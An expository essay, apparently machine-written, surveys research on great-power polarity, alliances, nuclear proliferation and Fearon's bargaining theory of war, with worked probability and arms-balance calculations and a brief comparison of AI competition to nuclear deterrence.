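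One reason for caution is that Wayman's bipolar periods are mostly not the kind Waltz had in mind. They make up 66 percent of the 150 years, or about 99 years, and only about 20 of those fall in the Cold War, since the data end in 1965. The other 80 or so come from before 1945, when Waltz and Mearsheimer would say there were several great powers. The rule counts a period as bipolar when the top two powers had most of the capability, which could be true even if three or four others were strong enough to decide a war.

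The other reason is that huge wars are rare. Vasquez points out that the Thirty Years War, the War of the Spanish Succession, the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars all occurred in multipolar periods. But if Europe was multipolar until 1945, as Mearsheimer holds, then 450 of the 494 years from 1495 to 1989 were multipolar, and a war placed at random would have a 91 percent chance of falling in a multipolar year. The chance that all five would do so is $0.91^5$, or about 63 percent, so this is the most likely result even if the number of powers made no difference.

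The evidence on periods with a single dominant power is even more confusing. William Thompson's *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (1986) covers 1494 to 1983 and measures power mainly by navies. It found less warfare when one state was dominant, or nearly so, than when there were two or several leading powers. Rasler and Thompson's *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change* likewise associates a lower concentration of power with a higher probability of conflict. Levy's chapter, by contrast, found that the biggest wars occurred in unipolar periods.

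That contradiction comes largely from how the two scholars label periods. Levy counted some years as unipolar in which one state fought everyone else for control of Europe and eventually lost. He labelled 1797 to 1815 unipolar because of France's strength under Napoleon. A critic, Michael Wallace, objected that Britain was contesting French dominance the whole time. The label determines whether the Napoleonic Wars count as evidence against having one dominant power or against having several powers.

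### Tight alliances

Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting ties depends on how states align, which cannot be inferred from the number of powers, so Wayman measured alliances separately. He counted each group of great powers that had all promised to defend one another as one bloc, added the number of great powers outside any bloc, and divided the sum by the total number of great powers. Five powers with no alliances score 1. If three of them form a bloc, the score is 3/5, or 0.6, and if the other two also ally, it is 2/5, or 0.4.

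This score had almost no correlation with the concentration of power between 1815 and 1965 (0.01 and 0.12 for Wayman's two measures of power). The world wars broke out when there were several powers but their alliances had hardened into opposing camps. By the early 1970s, in contrast, Europe still had two dominant powers, but trade and diplomacy between their camps were increasing. Wayman concluded that Waltz could be right about power while Deutsch and Singer were right about alignments, and that the safest combination might be two dominant powers with loose alliances.

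Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, also studied blocs, but included those of smaller states. He measured how many blocs there were, how tightly each held together and how distinct they were from one another. He found no support for the usual claims about polarity and war, but in the twentieth century war was linked to blocs becoming tighter. He reasoned that a change in the international system creates more uncertainty than any particular arrangement, because leaders can learn to live with one that stays the same. According to Vasquez, nearly 80 percent of the wars with three or more participants between 1816 and 1965 began while blocs were tightening, and none began while they were loosening.

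In Wayman's twentieth-century data, a loosening of alliances tended to come before less war, with a correlation of −0.48. In the nineteenth century, which is again the exception, it tended to come before more war, with a correlation of 0.31. Wayman suggested that nineteenth-century governments left their blocs when they sensed danger, so that they could choose their partners later, but he had no measure of hostility to test this with.

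It is also hard to know whether tight alliances cause wars or only form when war is already likely. Governments that expect to be attacked look for allies, so blocs would tighten before a war even if the tightening did not make war more likely. Christensen and Snyder's account of 1914 suggests that it did, but a correlation between blocs and wars cannot separate the effect of alliances from the effect of the fear that produced them.

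Vasquez combines the findings into three proposed conditions for a world war: several great powers, alliances that divide them into two hostile blocs, and no clear superiority of one bloc over the other. Both world wars fit these conditions, but he formulated them with those wars in mind, so only future cases could properly test them.

### Looking further back

Because the modern record contains so few changes in the number of great powers, some scholars have looked for older ones. In *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, Hopf (1991) compared Europe from 1495 to 1521, when it had several great powers, with Europe from 1521 to 1559, when it had two. The level of conflict hardly changed. Hopf attributed this to the advantages of attack: the military technology of the time, the ease with which a conqueror could use what he had taken, and leaders' beliefs about whether aggression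 would pay.

A strength of this comparison is that the change in the number of powers did not coincide with the invention of nuclear weapons, but it is only one change in one region. In a later exchange, *Polarity and International Stability* (Midlarsky and Hopf, 1993), Midlarsky suggested that several powers are more dangerous than two only when the things they want are scarce, which could explain why the sixteenth century did not follow Waltz's rule. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) also raises a difficulty for Hopf's own explanation. It argues that wars have been less frequent when military technology and organisation favoured attackers, and gives the unusually peaceful nineteenth century as an example.

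Systems of exactly three powers are rarer still. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, found no clear case in modern history, so he studied three ancient ones: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. Because smaller wars often left no reliable record, he counted only "central wars", which were intense, involved most of the great powers, and could threaten the survival of at least one.

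Motin concludes that such wars are more likely among three powers than among two or among four or more. He also reports that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, and that when one power began to collapse, the other two rushed to seize what they could. The alliances fit the idea that a weak power should fear being left alone with a strong one. But if the two weaker powers reliably help each other, the strongest has less to gain from attacking, which makes it harder to explain why three powers would be the most prone to such wars.

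The choice of cases could have affected the result. Motin leaves out at least eight ancient or medieval systems of three powers that other scholars have identified, because those scholars define a great power differently. He also rejects Schweller's description of the 1930s as tripolar. All three of his cases had a strongest, a middle and a weakest power, so they provide little evidence about three equal powers. Motin believes that the United States, China and Russia form a tripolar system today, but unlike these countries, his ancient powers could not destroy one another's cities within an hour.

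### Why the results conflict

| Study | Period | Measure of power or alliances | Measure of war | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | 1820–1965 | Concentration index | Nation-months | Concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth |
| Bueno de Mesquita | 1816–1965 | Number, tightness and distinctness of blocs | Occurrence and duration | Tightening blocs went with war in the twentieth century |
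| Wayman | 1815–1965 | Share of the top two powers; alliance blocs | Nation-months and number of wars | Two dominant powers went with smaller wars |
| Levy (1985) | Five centuries | Historians' consensus on the number of powers | Frequency, severity and magnitude | Two powers had more frequent but smaller wars than several |
| Thompson | 1494–1983 | Shares of naval power | Warfare among leading powers | One dominant power had less warfare than two or several |
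| Hopf | 1495–1559 | Several powers, then two | Level of conflict | Little change |
| Mansfield | Nineteenth and twentieth centuries | Concentration, divided into number and inequality | Number of wars begun | Most wars at moderate concentration |
| Motin | Three ancient systems | Three great powers | Central wars | Three powers were the most warlike |

Part of the disagreement is about what "polarity" means. Geller and Singer (1998), in *War-prone systems*, complain that some scholars use the word for the number of major states and others for the number of alliance clusters. Scholars who study alliances also measure them differently. When Wayman compared his own measure with eight published ones, some of the measures that covered all states gave opposite results.

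Measures of how countries group into blocs can disagree sharply. The 1950s had the tightest opposing blocs of any decade since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's measure, but were also one of the four decades with the most separate poles by an earlier count of Bueno de Mesquita's. Bueno de Mesquita included small states, and for 1960 he found a separate cluster made up of Finland and Mongolia. Adding it to the ten other clusters raised the number of pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, the same increase that adding NATO would have caused. Wayman's approach seems more sensible for studying wars between great powers, but it leaves out small allies, and a quarrel involving such an ally set off the First World War.

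Scholars also disagree about which wars belong in the data. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward 2002) lists ten wars since 1816 with a great power on each side. The list includes the two world wars, but also two border clashes between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938 and 1939. The last is the Korean War, which counts because the Correlates of War project classifies China as a great power from 1950 onward. A scholar who thinks China was not yet a great power would count no such wars since 1945.

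The biggest problem is the shortage of independent cases, which better definitions would not solve. Even in 150 years of data, the number of great powers changes only occasionally, and the years between changes share the same leaders, grievances and weapons. Waltz compared systems of two great powers with systems of several, but the modern record contains only one clear change to two powers. It happened in 1945, the year nuclear weapons arrived and the deadliest war in history ended. Adding more years of Cold War data makes the estimates look more precise but does not separate the effects of these events.

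### How much does a long peace prove?

The two superpowers never fought each other directly, and many people regard this as the best evidence for the safety of a two-power world. How surprising was it? Suppose that wars between great powers come at random, on average once in 25 years, whatever the number of powers. The chance of no such war in 45 years is then

$$e^{-45/25} = e^{-1.8} \approx 0.17$$

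A quiet period of 45 years would therefore happen by chance about 17 percent of the time.

If having two powers halves the risk, to one war in 50 years, the chance of 45 years without a war rises to about 41 percent, roughly two and a half times as high. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 71 percent confident that two powers are safer. Even the extreme theory that two great powers never fight would make those peaceful years only six times as likely as they would be if having two powers made no difference. Any other theory that predicted peace in those years gets the same six-to-one support, including the theory that nuclear weapons prevented war.

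The result also depends on the assumed frequency of wars. Siverson and Ward quote a 1991 estimate by Levy that, based on the previous five centuries, 44 years without war among the leading states had a probability of about 0.5 percent, which implies a war roughly every eight years. Levy's later review, *War and Peace* (2002), put the long-run average at about one great-power war per decade, which gives 45 years without one a probability of about 1 percent. It also noted that such wars had become steadily rarer over those centuries but more severe. Siverson and Ward's own count of ten wars in eighteen decades gives a probability of about 8 percent. A long peace therefore looks most unusual if wars are assumed to have been as frequent in the twentieth century as in the sixteenth.

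Siverson and Ward try to show that 42 years of peace among the great powers was not remarkable. They counted every run of 42 consecutive years in which a particular pair of great powers stayed at peace, and found 881 such runs in a total of 2,660 years of peace summed across pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the runs overlap, so the 103 peaceful years between the United States and Britain supply 62 of them. Levy's estimate was also about peace within ten pairs at the same time, which is much harder to achieve than peace within one pair.

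Their comparison of whole periods is more persuasive. There were on average about 20 pairs of great powers between 1871 and 1913, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000. Each period had one war that may or may not count as a war between great powers: the Russo-Japanese War in the first and the Korean War in the second. The earlier period had nearly twice as many pairs that could have gone to war, but about as few wars. If the Korean War counts, pairs of great powers spent 99 months at war between 1947 and 2000, more than the 78 months between 1816 and 1913. By that measure, the years after 1945 were not especially peaceful, even among great powers.

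The rest of the world was not at peace either. Vasquez cites a count of 251 international crises between 1945 and 1985. The absence of a third world war matters far more than the number of crises, but each crisis that drew in the superpowers could have led to one, and luck may have helped prevent it.

The larger claim that war is dying out has a similar problem. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence, including war, had declined over the long run. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the claim about war in *Only the Dead* (2019) and discussed the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he said he had hoped to find that Pinker was right. He examined three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. He found no change for most of the past two centuries, and some evidence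 of an increase before the Cold War ended.

Failure to find a decline does not prove that the risk has stayed the same, because wars are rare enough to hide a moderate change in either direction. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 45 years without a great-power war cannot even rule out an underlying rate of one every 15 years. Wars also vary greatly in size, which makes trends harder to detect. Braumoeller was struck by how far some wars escalate while most stay small. When one or two wars account for most of the deaths in a record, a single new war can abruptly change the average, as in 1914, when the First World War ended 99 years without a general war in Europe.

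Braumoeller thought that international orders (groups of states with shared rules, such as the Concert of Europe) predict conflict better than the passage of time. That agrees with the results from Travlos's scale. But he also said that the subject had few studies and little theory, and that nobody yet knew how to design an order that would keep the peace.

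## What happened as more states acquired nuclear weapons?

The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for more actors acquiring a potentially decisive technology. The United States was the only nuclear state in 1945, the only year in which nuclear weapons have been used in war. By 1981 there were seven nuclear states, counting India and Israel, and today there are nine.

### More may be better, or worse

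In a conventional war even the loser can expect to survive, so leaders are tempted to gamble when they see some chance of winning. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a nuclear-armed opponent removes this temptation. Leaders do not need to know exactly how many warheads would get through, because the prospect of losing two cities would deter them almost as much as the prospect of losing ten. He concluded that misjudging an enemy's strength would matter much less, and that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make war rarer. If he was right, the number of great powers also matters less than it did before 1945, because his argument that two great powers are safer than several rests largely on the danger of miscalculation.

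Waltz thought a small arsenal would be enough for deterrence if part of it could survive an attack, if its owner did not have to fire early in response to a possible false alarm, and if nobody could set it off by accident or without orders. The first condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee destroying the rest. Waltz suggested that a minor power could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, leaving its enemies unsure what it had.

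In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which he and Waltz debated the question, Scott Sagan objected that the people who handle these weapons work in military organisations with their own routines and interests. Officers often expect war sooner or later, and they are trained to focus on victory rather than its aftermath. Sagan therefore expected them to favour preventive war, which means attacking now because they expect to be weaker later. He also expected armed forces to prefer new missiles to shelters for their existing ones, and to correct mistakes only after a failure.

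His best evidence comes from the United States. In 1954, five years after the first Soviet nuclear test, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, favoured starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the American mainland. President Eisenhower rejected preventive war, asking a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" The navy's leaders also resisted the missile submarines that became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, and the programme's supporters had to seek help from civilians outside the navy.

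These cases show what officers wanted, but civilian leaders overruled them each time. Sagan accepts that the cases do not prove the United States came close to a preventive war. He worries more about states where the armed forces run or dominate the government. Pakistan's military-led government started a war in 1965 to take Kashmir before India finished building up its forces, though neither country had nuclear weapons then.

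Both superpowers planned attacks on China's nuclear programme. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs thought a strike on Chinese nuclear sites was feasible, and American officials asked Moscow to take part or at least acquiesce. Moscow refused, and fear of Soviet retaliation helped dissuade the Americans. In 1969 the Soviet armed forces prepared a strike, but the Soviet leadership held back, partly because the United States put its nuclear forces on alert. Both times, the likely reaction of the other superpower helped protect China, which gives some support to the idea that additional powers restrain conflict between two others.

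Accidents seem to be the clearest way in which more nuclear states cause harm, because every arsenal adds some risk of its own. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. But arsenals differ greatly. Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer nuclear states, which had very few weapons and kept them in parts, away from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them. Nine arsenals stored that way could be less prone to accidents than two large ones ready for immediate launch.

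### Why the danger might rise before it falls

*An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (1982) made a formal case for giving more states nuclear weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but probably won't if both do, because each fears retaliation. Under these assumptions, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance of a conflict between two states turning nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

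Counting pairs shows where this shape comes from. If $n$ out of $N$ states have nuclear weapons, the number of mixed pairs, in which only one side has them, is

$$n(N-n)$$

Among ten states, there are 9 mixed pairs (one state with nuclear weapons and one without) if one state is armed, 25 if five are, 9 again if nine are, and none if all ten are. In a world of about 190 states, today's nine nuclear states form 1,629 mixed pairs, and a tenth would raise the total to 1,800. The number would keep rising until 95 states had nuclear weapons, so spreading them at random would be a bad idea even on these assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker favoured arming only states that face a nuclear-armed enemy. Arming such a state removes one dangerous mixed pair, and most of the mixed pairs it creates are between states with little to fight about.

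The argument also needs nuclear pairs to be extremely safe. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of nuclear war in a mixed pair and $q$ the chance in a pair where both sides are armed. If both chances are small, one holder among $N$ states gives a total risk of about $(N-1)p$, while arming everyone gives about $N(N-1)q/2$. Arming everyone is the safer of the two only if

$$q < \frac{2p}{N}$$

With ten states, $q$ must be less than a fifth of $p$. With 190, it must be less than a ninety-fifth.

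Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, doubted that most models could determine whether adding nuclear states makes war more likely. If a tenth state joins nine equally dangerous nuclear states and all of them become more cautious, the total risk of a deliberate nuclear war falls only if each state's own risk drops by more than about a tenth. A theory that predicts more caution, but not how much, therefore can't determine whether the total risk rises or falls. They thought that accidents and other unintended events were probably the main danger.

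### What the statistics show

In *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, Asal and Beardsley (2007) compared the violence in international crises with the number of nuclear states involved. Crises with nuclear participants were more likely to end without violence, and war became less likely as the number of nuclear participants rose, even after controlling for other kinds of power. But they warned that adding nuclear states to a crisis would not necessarily prevent war, because nuclear states partly choose which crises to enter and may avoid those most likely to become wars. *Nuclear Presence and Crisis Escalation Stability* (Sanchez 2010), a master's thesis using the same crisis database, found no significant link between the presence of a nuclear state and escalation.

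Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* and found that war was more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons, and much less likely when both did. But pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons took more risks in minor disputes. Scholars call this combination the stability-instability paradox. Each side may feel freer to start a small war if neither dares to start a nuclear one.

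*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) re-examined the evidence and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other. Earlier work had implied that they were about 2.7 million times less likely to do so. The paper also found that pairs with only one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict, but not more war.

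A figure of 2.7 million is hard to believe because there are so few nuclear pairs to observe. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) gives the totals for 1954 to 2010. A pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year. The conflict scores in these data run from 0 to 7.

| States with nuclear weapons in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
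| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

The 1,115 pair-years include the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan fought over part of Kashmir and more than 1,000 people died. If that was the only war, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one war per 200 pair-years to one per 44,000. This is too little evidence to establish a millionfold reduction or to rule out a large one. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* counted only one other case in which the forces of two nuclear states had fought each other, the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969. India and Pakistan have since exchanged air strikes.

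Bitter rivals have the strongest reasons to seek nuclear weapons, so the table's highest average, for nuclear pairs, does not show that the weapons cause conflict. Five of the 44 pairs in the bottom row account for about 85 percent of its conflict, and 25 had none. The top row is a poor comparison because most of its pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no quarrel.

Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three rivalries separately: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined other pairs of states into an artificial comparison to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. Only one rivalry fitted the paradox. This method makes a fairer comparison than pooling thousands of unrelated pairs, but three cases are too few to support a general law.

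The evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners bolder has also weakened. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data with methods that allow for differences between pairs of states, and found that this effect was not robust. The deterrent effect was robust, with other states targeting nuclear states in military disputes less often. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict, in which rivals act through others instead of attacking each other directly, and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it.

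The best-supported finding is thus that nuclear weapons protect the states that own them. Some of the violence between nuclear rivals may move elsewhere. The effect on full-scale war remains uncertain. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so these studies can't show whether more nuclear states would make one more likely.

### From two large arsenals to three

For most of the nuclear age, only two countries had large arsenals. Public estimates for early 2025 put the military stockpiles at about 3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,300 for Russia and 600 for China. The Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 by 2030. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It never covered China, and it expired in February 2026.

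Two rivals can both settle for equality. Among three, each may want as many weapons as the other two combined, in case they attack together. Call the arsenals $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose that the first two states both meet this standard:

$$a = b + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = a + c$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives $a = a + 2c$, so $c = 0$. Two states can both match the combined total of their rivals only if the third has no weapons. If three states start with 1,000 warheads each and keep building up to their rivals' combined total, they will have 2,000 each after one round, 4,000 after two and 8,000 after three.

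A weaker standard is feasible. If each state wants at least a fraction $r$ of the other two arsenals combined, adding up the three demands gives

$$a + b + c \geq 2r(a + b + c)$$

so $r$ cannot be more than one half. Three equal arsenals meet that limit exactly.

Waltz would reply that none of these states needs parity. In 1981 he put the American arsenal at ten thousand warheads and the Soviet one at six thousand, but he thought the difference did not matter because neither side could destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape ruin. He also argued that states cannot combine their nuclear forces as they can their armies, because using nuclear weapons might be suicidal and no government would entrust that decision to another.

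On this view, a state needs a secure second strike, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities even after absorbing its nuclear attack. Whether a third arsenal threatens that ability depends on how easily an attacker can find and destroy the weapons. Suppose that each of three states has $M$ warheads, that it needs $D$ survivors to deter an attack, and that each attacking warhead destroys $f$ of the victim's warheads on average. Against one attacker and against two, the victim needs

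$$M \geq \frac{D}{1-f} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \geq \frac{D}{1-2f}$$

If $D$ is 100 and $f$ is 0.1, the state needs 112 warheads against one attacker and only slightly more, 125, against two. If $f$ is 0.4, it needs 167 against one and 500 against two. If $f$ is 0.5 or more, no number is enough against two attackers whose arsenals are each the same size as its own. Submarines and mobile missiles lower $f$ because they are hard to find, so they can do more for deterrence than extra warheads. AI that could track them would raise $f$. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes that both attackers fire all their warheads, which would leave each unable to deter the other.

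Intriligator and Brito used a related model of two rivals to argue that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. With $D$ at 100 and $f$ at 0.5, for example, two states with 150 warheads each would be vulnerable, while two with 300 each would not. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objected that their results rest on questionable assumptions about when leaders would launch a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like. A leader who would be deterred by 50 surviving warheads would not attack in either case.

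Governments may seek parity even if they do not need it. Sagan notes that both superpowers built far more weapons than a minimum deterrent required, which Waltz attributed to decades of fuzzy thinking. Military planners who want to destroy enemy missiles, rather than only threaten cities, also need more warheads when a third arsenal adds targets. The algebra of three arsenals may therefore better explain how many weapons states build than whether they can deter one another.

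### How far the comparison extends to AI

A government can know that a nuclear attack might destroy several of its cities even if it cannot count its rival's warheads exactly. A rival's AI is harder to assess, because satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the models inside it can do. The government may therefore not know enough about an unreleased model to fear it.

Nuclear weapons also remain useful when a rival improves its own. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but as Waltz noted, a better Soviet missile did not make American missiles useless, because missiles do not have to fight each other. AI systems that attack and defend computer networks compete directly with each other, so in this respect they resemble battleships. A few hundred warheads can deter a state that has thousands, but it is far from clear that a weaker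 AI model could deter the owner of a stronger one.

AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Each new bomb requires more uranium or plutonium, but anyone who has a trained model's file and enough chips can run it. Waltz welcomed only a slow spread of nuclear weapons and thought it fortunate that states so rarely acquired them. The number of nuclear states has grown by two in the 45 years since he wrote, whereas Chinese AI models trail American ones by only months.

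Civilian use blurs the line between peaceful and military programmes for both nuclear technology and AI. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) reports that even training nuclear scientists or supplying research reactors makes the spread of weapons more likely. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten attacks by states on nuclear programmes, and many of the targets were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. But a power reactor is a different object from a warhead, and inspectors can check whether nuclear material has gone missing. The same AI model can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix or for an attacker to exploit, and its owner can switch between these uses without any material going missing.

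## Why can two rivals fail to keep a bargain that both prefer to war?

Copeland's declining state attacks because it expects to lose ground, and Waltz's rivals fight because they misjudge each other. Neither account explains why the two sides don't settle first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that wars destroy lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever result the war produced. Anarchy explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why a state would choose something so destructive when it could negotiate. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), this framing has reshaped the field, and textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining.

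### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two states that can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each on average, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range. If the stake is worth 1, state A would win with probability $p$, and war would cost the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$, then A's share can lie anywhere between

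$$p - c_A \quad\text{and}\quad p + c_B$$

The range of bargains that both states prefer to war is as wide as their combined cost of fighting. If war cost each state $45, any split from $5 to $95 would be better for both than fighting, so the most destructive wars are the hardest to explain.

A change in military strength moves the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't shrink it. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, both sides prefer any deal that gives A between $50 and $90. On this view, neither equality nor a clear hierarchy prevents war by itself, which may be one reason why studies of concentration and war have produced inconsistent results.

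The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy taking risks with their countries (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception) and that the two sides can divide what they are disputing. It also assumes that they can find a deal and keep it, which is where most bargaining fails.

### Secrets and bluffs

If both states feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. The same is true whenever each puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from private information, such as secret plans or a hidden willingness to suffer losses. Since the leaders could then avoid a war by sharing what they know, he looks for what stops them from doing so.

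Suppose A can demand any part of the $100, and B must accept or fight. Both know that each side would have an even chance of winning a war and that fighting would cost A $20, but A does not know whether it would cost B $10 or $30. A demand for $60 is safe, because B would gain nothing by fighting over the remaining $40, even if war would cost it only $10. A demand for $80 succeeds only if war would cost B $30. If A thinks that is 70 percent likely, the larger demand has a 70 percent chance of bringing it $80 and a 30 percent chance of leading to a war worth $30 to it. That averages $65, which is more than the safe $60, so a rational A would accept a 30 percent chance of war.

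B cannot solve this by saying it is tough, because a weaker B would say the same to get the smaller demand. To be believed, B has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which also creates a risk of war. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

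States also hide their strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat the attack.

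Lake and Wan read Waltz's case for two great powers as an early version of this argument, but one rival with something to hide is enough to cause the problem.

Private information leaves some wars unexplained. If a rival may have military secrets, rational leaders should take its firmness in a crisis as a sign that they are less likely to win. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders did this, and he suggests that flawed reasoning may cause more overconfidence than secrecy does. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points to wars that broke out as uncertainty fell. Britain understood Hitler's aims better in August 1939 than a year earlier, and this made it more willing to fight. In the standard models of private information, by contrast, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants would always rather concede it than fight.

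### Stakes that nobody can split

Some stakes seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. Fearon accepts indivisible stakes as a logical reason for war but doubts that they matter much in practice, because states can usually compensate each other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or with concessions on other issues.

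Powell argues that this is not a separate reason. If the $100 were a single banknote, the two states could toss a coin for it. Each would have the same even chance of winning as in a war and would save $20. But the loser would have nothing, and could still expect $30 from fighting. Both states prefer the coin toss to war, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

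The coin toss is an example of a commitment problem, in which a bargain that all sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The two states may fight for this reason even if they understand each other perfectly.

One form of the problem comes from the advantage of striking first. If attacking first raised either state's chance of winning to 75 percent, a surprise attack would be worth $55 to each, and no split of $100 gives both sides that much. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated this advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the range of bargains both sides prefer to war and make bluffing more dangerous.

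Another form arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders feared he would use the advantage to demand more. The Winter War followed. Powell explains that if each concession shifts the military odds only slightly, the weaker side can keep conceding without ever preferring to fight. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly.

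### When attacking now pays

In a preventive war, the odds of winning change without any concession, because one side is growing faster than the other. Fearon's model shows how large that change must be to cause war. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, forever. They value a benefit in the next period at a fraction $d$ of the same benefit today, so the whole stream is worth $1/(1-d)$. If $d = 0.9$, the stream is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

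The winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on. The declining state would win with probability $p$ today, but its chance will fall by $D$ next period and stay there. War costs it $c$, once. Attacking now is therefore worth

$$\frac{p}{1-d} - c$$

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the present period is the entire stake, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will concede only enough to prevent a war, so the declining state will get no more than a war would then bring. Waiting is worth at most

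$$1 + d\left(\frac{p-D}{1-d} - c\right)$$

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Subtracting $dp/(1-d)$ from both sides leaves just $p$ on the left from the terms in $p$, and rearranging the rest gives

$$\frac{dD}{1-d} > 1 - p + c(1-d)$$

The left side is what the declining state loses in later periods because its power falls. On the right, $1-p$ is the most the rising state can add to the declining state's present share to compensate, and $c(1-d)$ is the saving from delaying the cost of war by one period.

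The condition holds only if the declining state's later threat to fight has some value, meaning that $(p-D)/(1-d)$ is greater than $c$. Otherwise, the rising state can take everything from the next period on, so waiting is worth at most 1 to the declining state.

With $d = 0.9$ and an even chance of winning today, the condition becomes $9D > 0.5 + 0.1c$.

| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of attacking now | Fall in its chance of winning that makes attack pay |
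|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | more than 6.7 points |
| 2 | 3 | more than 7.8 points |
| 3 | 2 | more than 8.9 points |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | none |

At a cost of 4, attacking is worth no more to the declining state than holding the entire stake for one period. The rising state can offer it that, and the declining state would rather accept than fight, even if it got nothing afterwards.

Suppose that war costs each side 1 and that the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop by 20 percentage points. A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side, while a war now would be worth only 4. But from the next period on, the rising state could cut its rival's share to 20 percent without provoking a war, so its promise of an equal split is not credible. Waiting is worth at most 2.8 to the declining state, less than war now, so it attacks. According to Fearon, the declining state fears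 the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked.

The same 20-point fall need not cause a war if it is spread over four periods. The rising state could offer its rival 85 percent of the stake in the first period, then 80, 75 and 70 percent, and 20 percent from then on. This offer is worth exactly 4 to the rival, the same as a war. A rising state can spread compensation for a slow decline over several periods, but before a sudden decline it can offer at most one period's stake.

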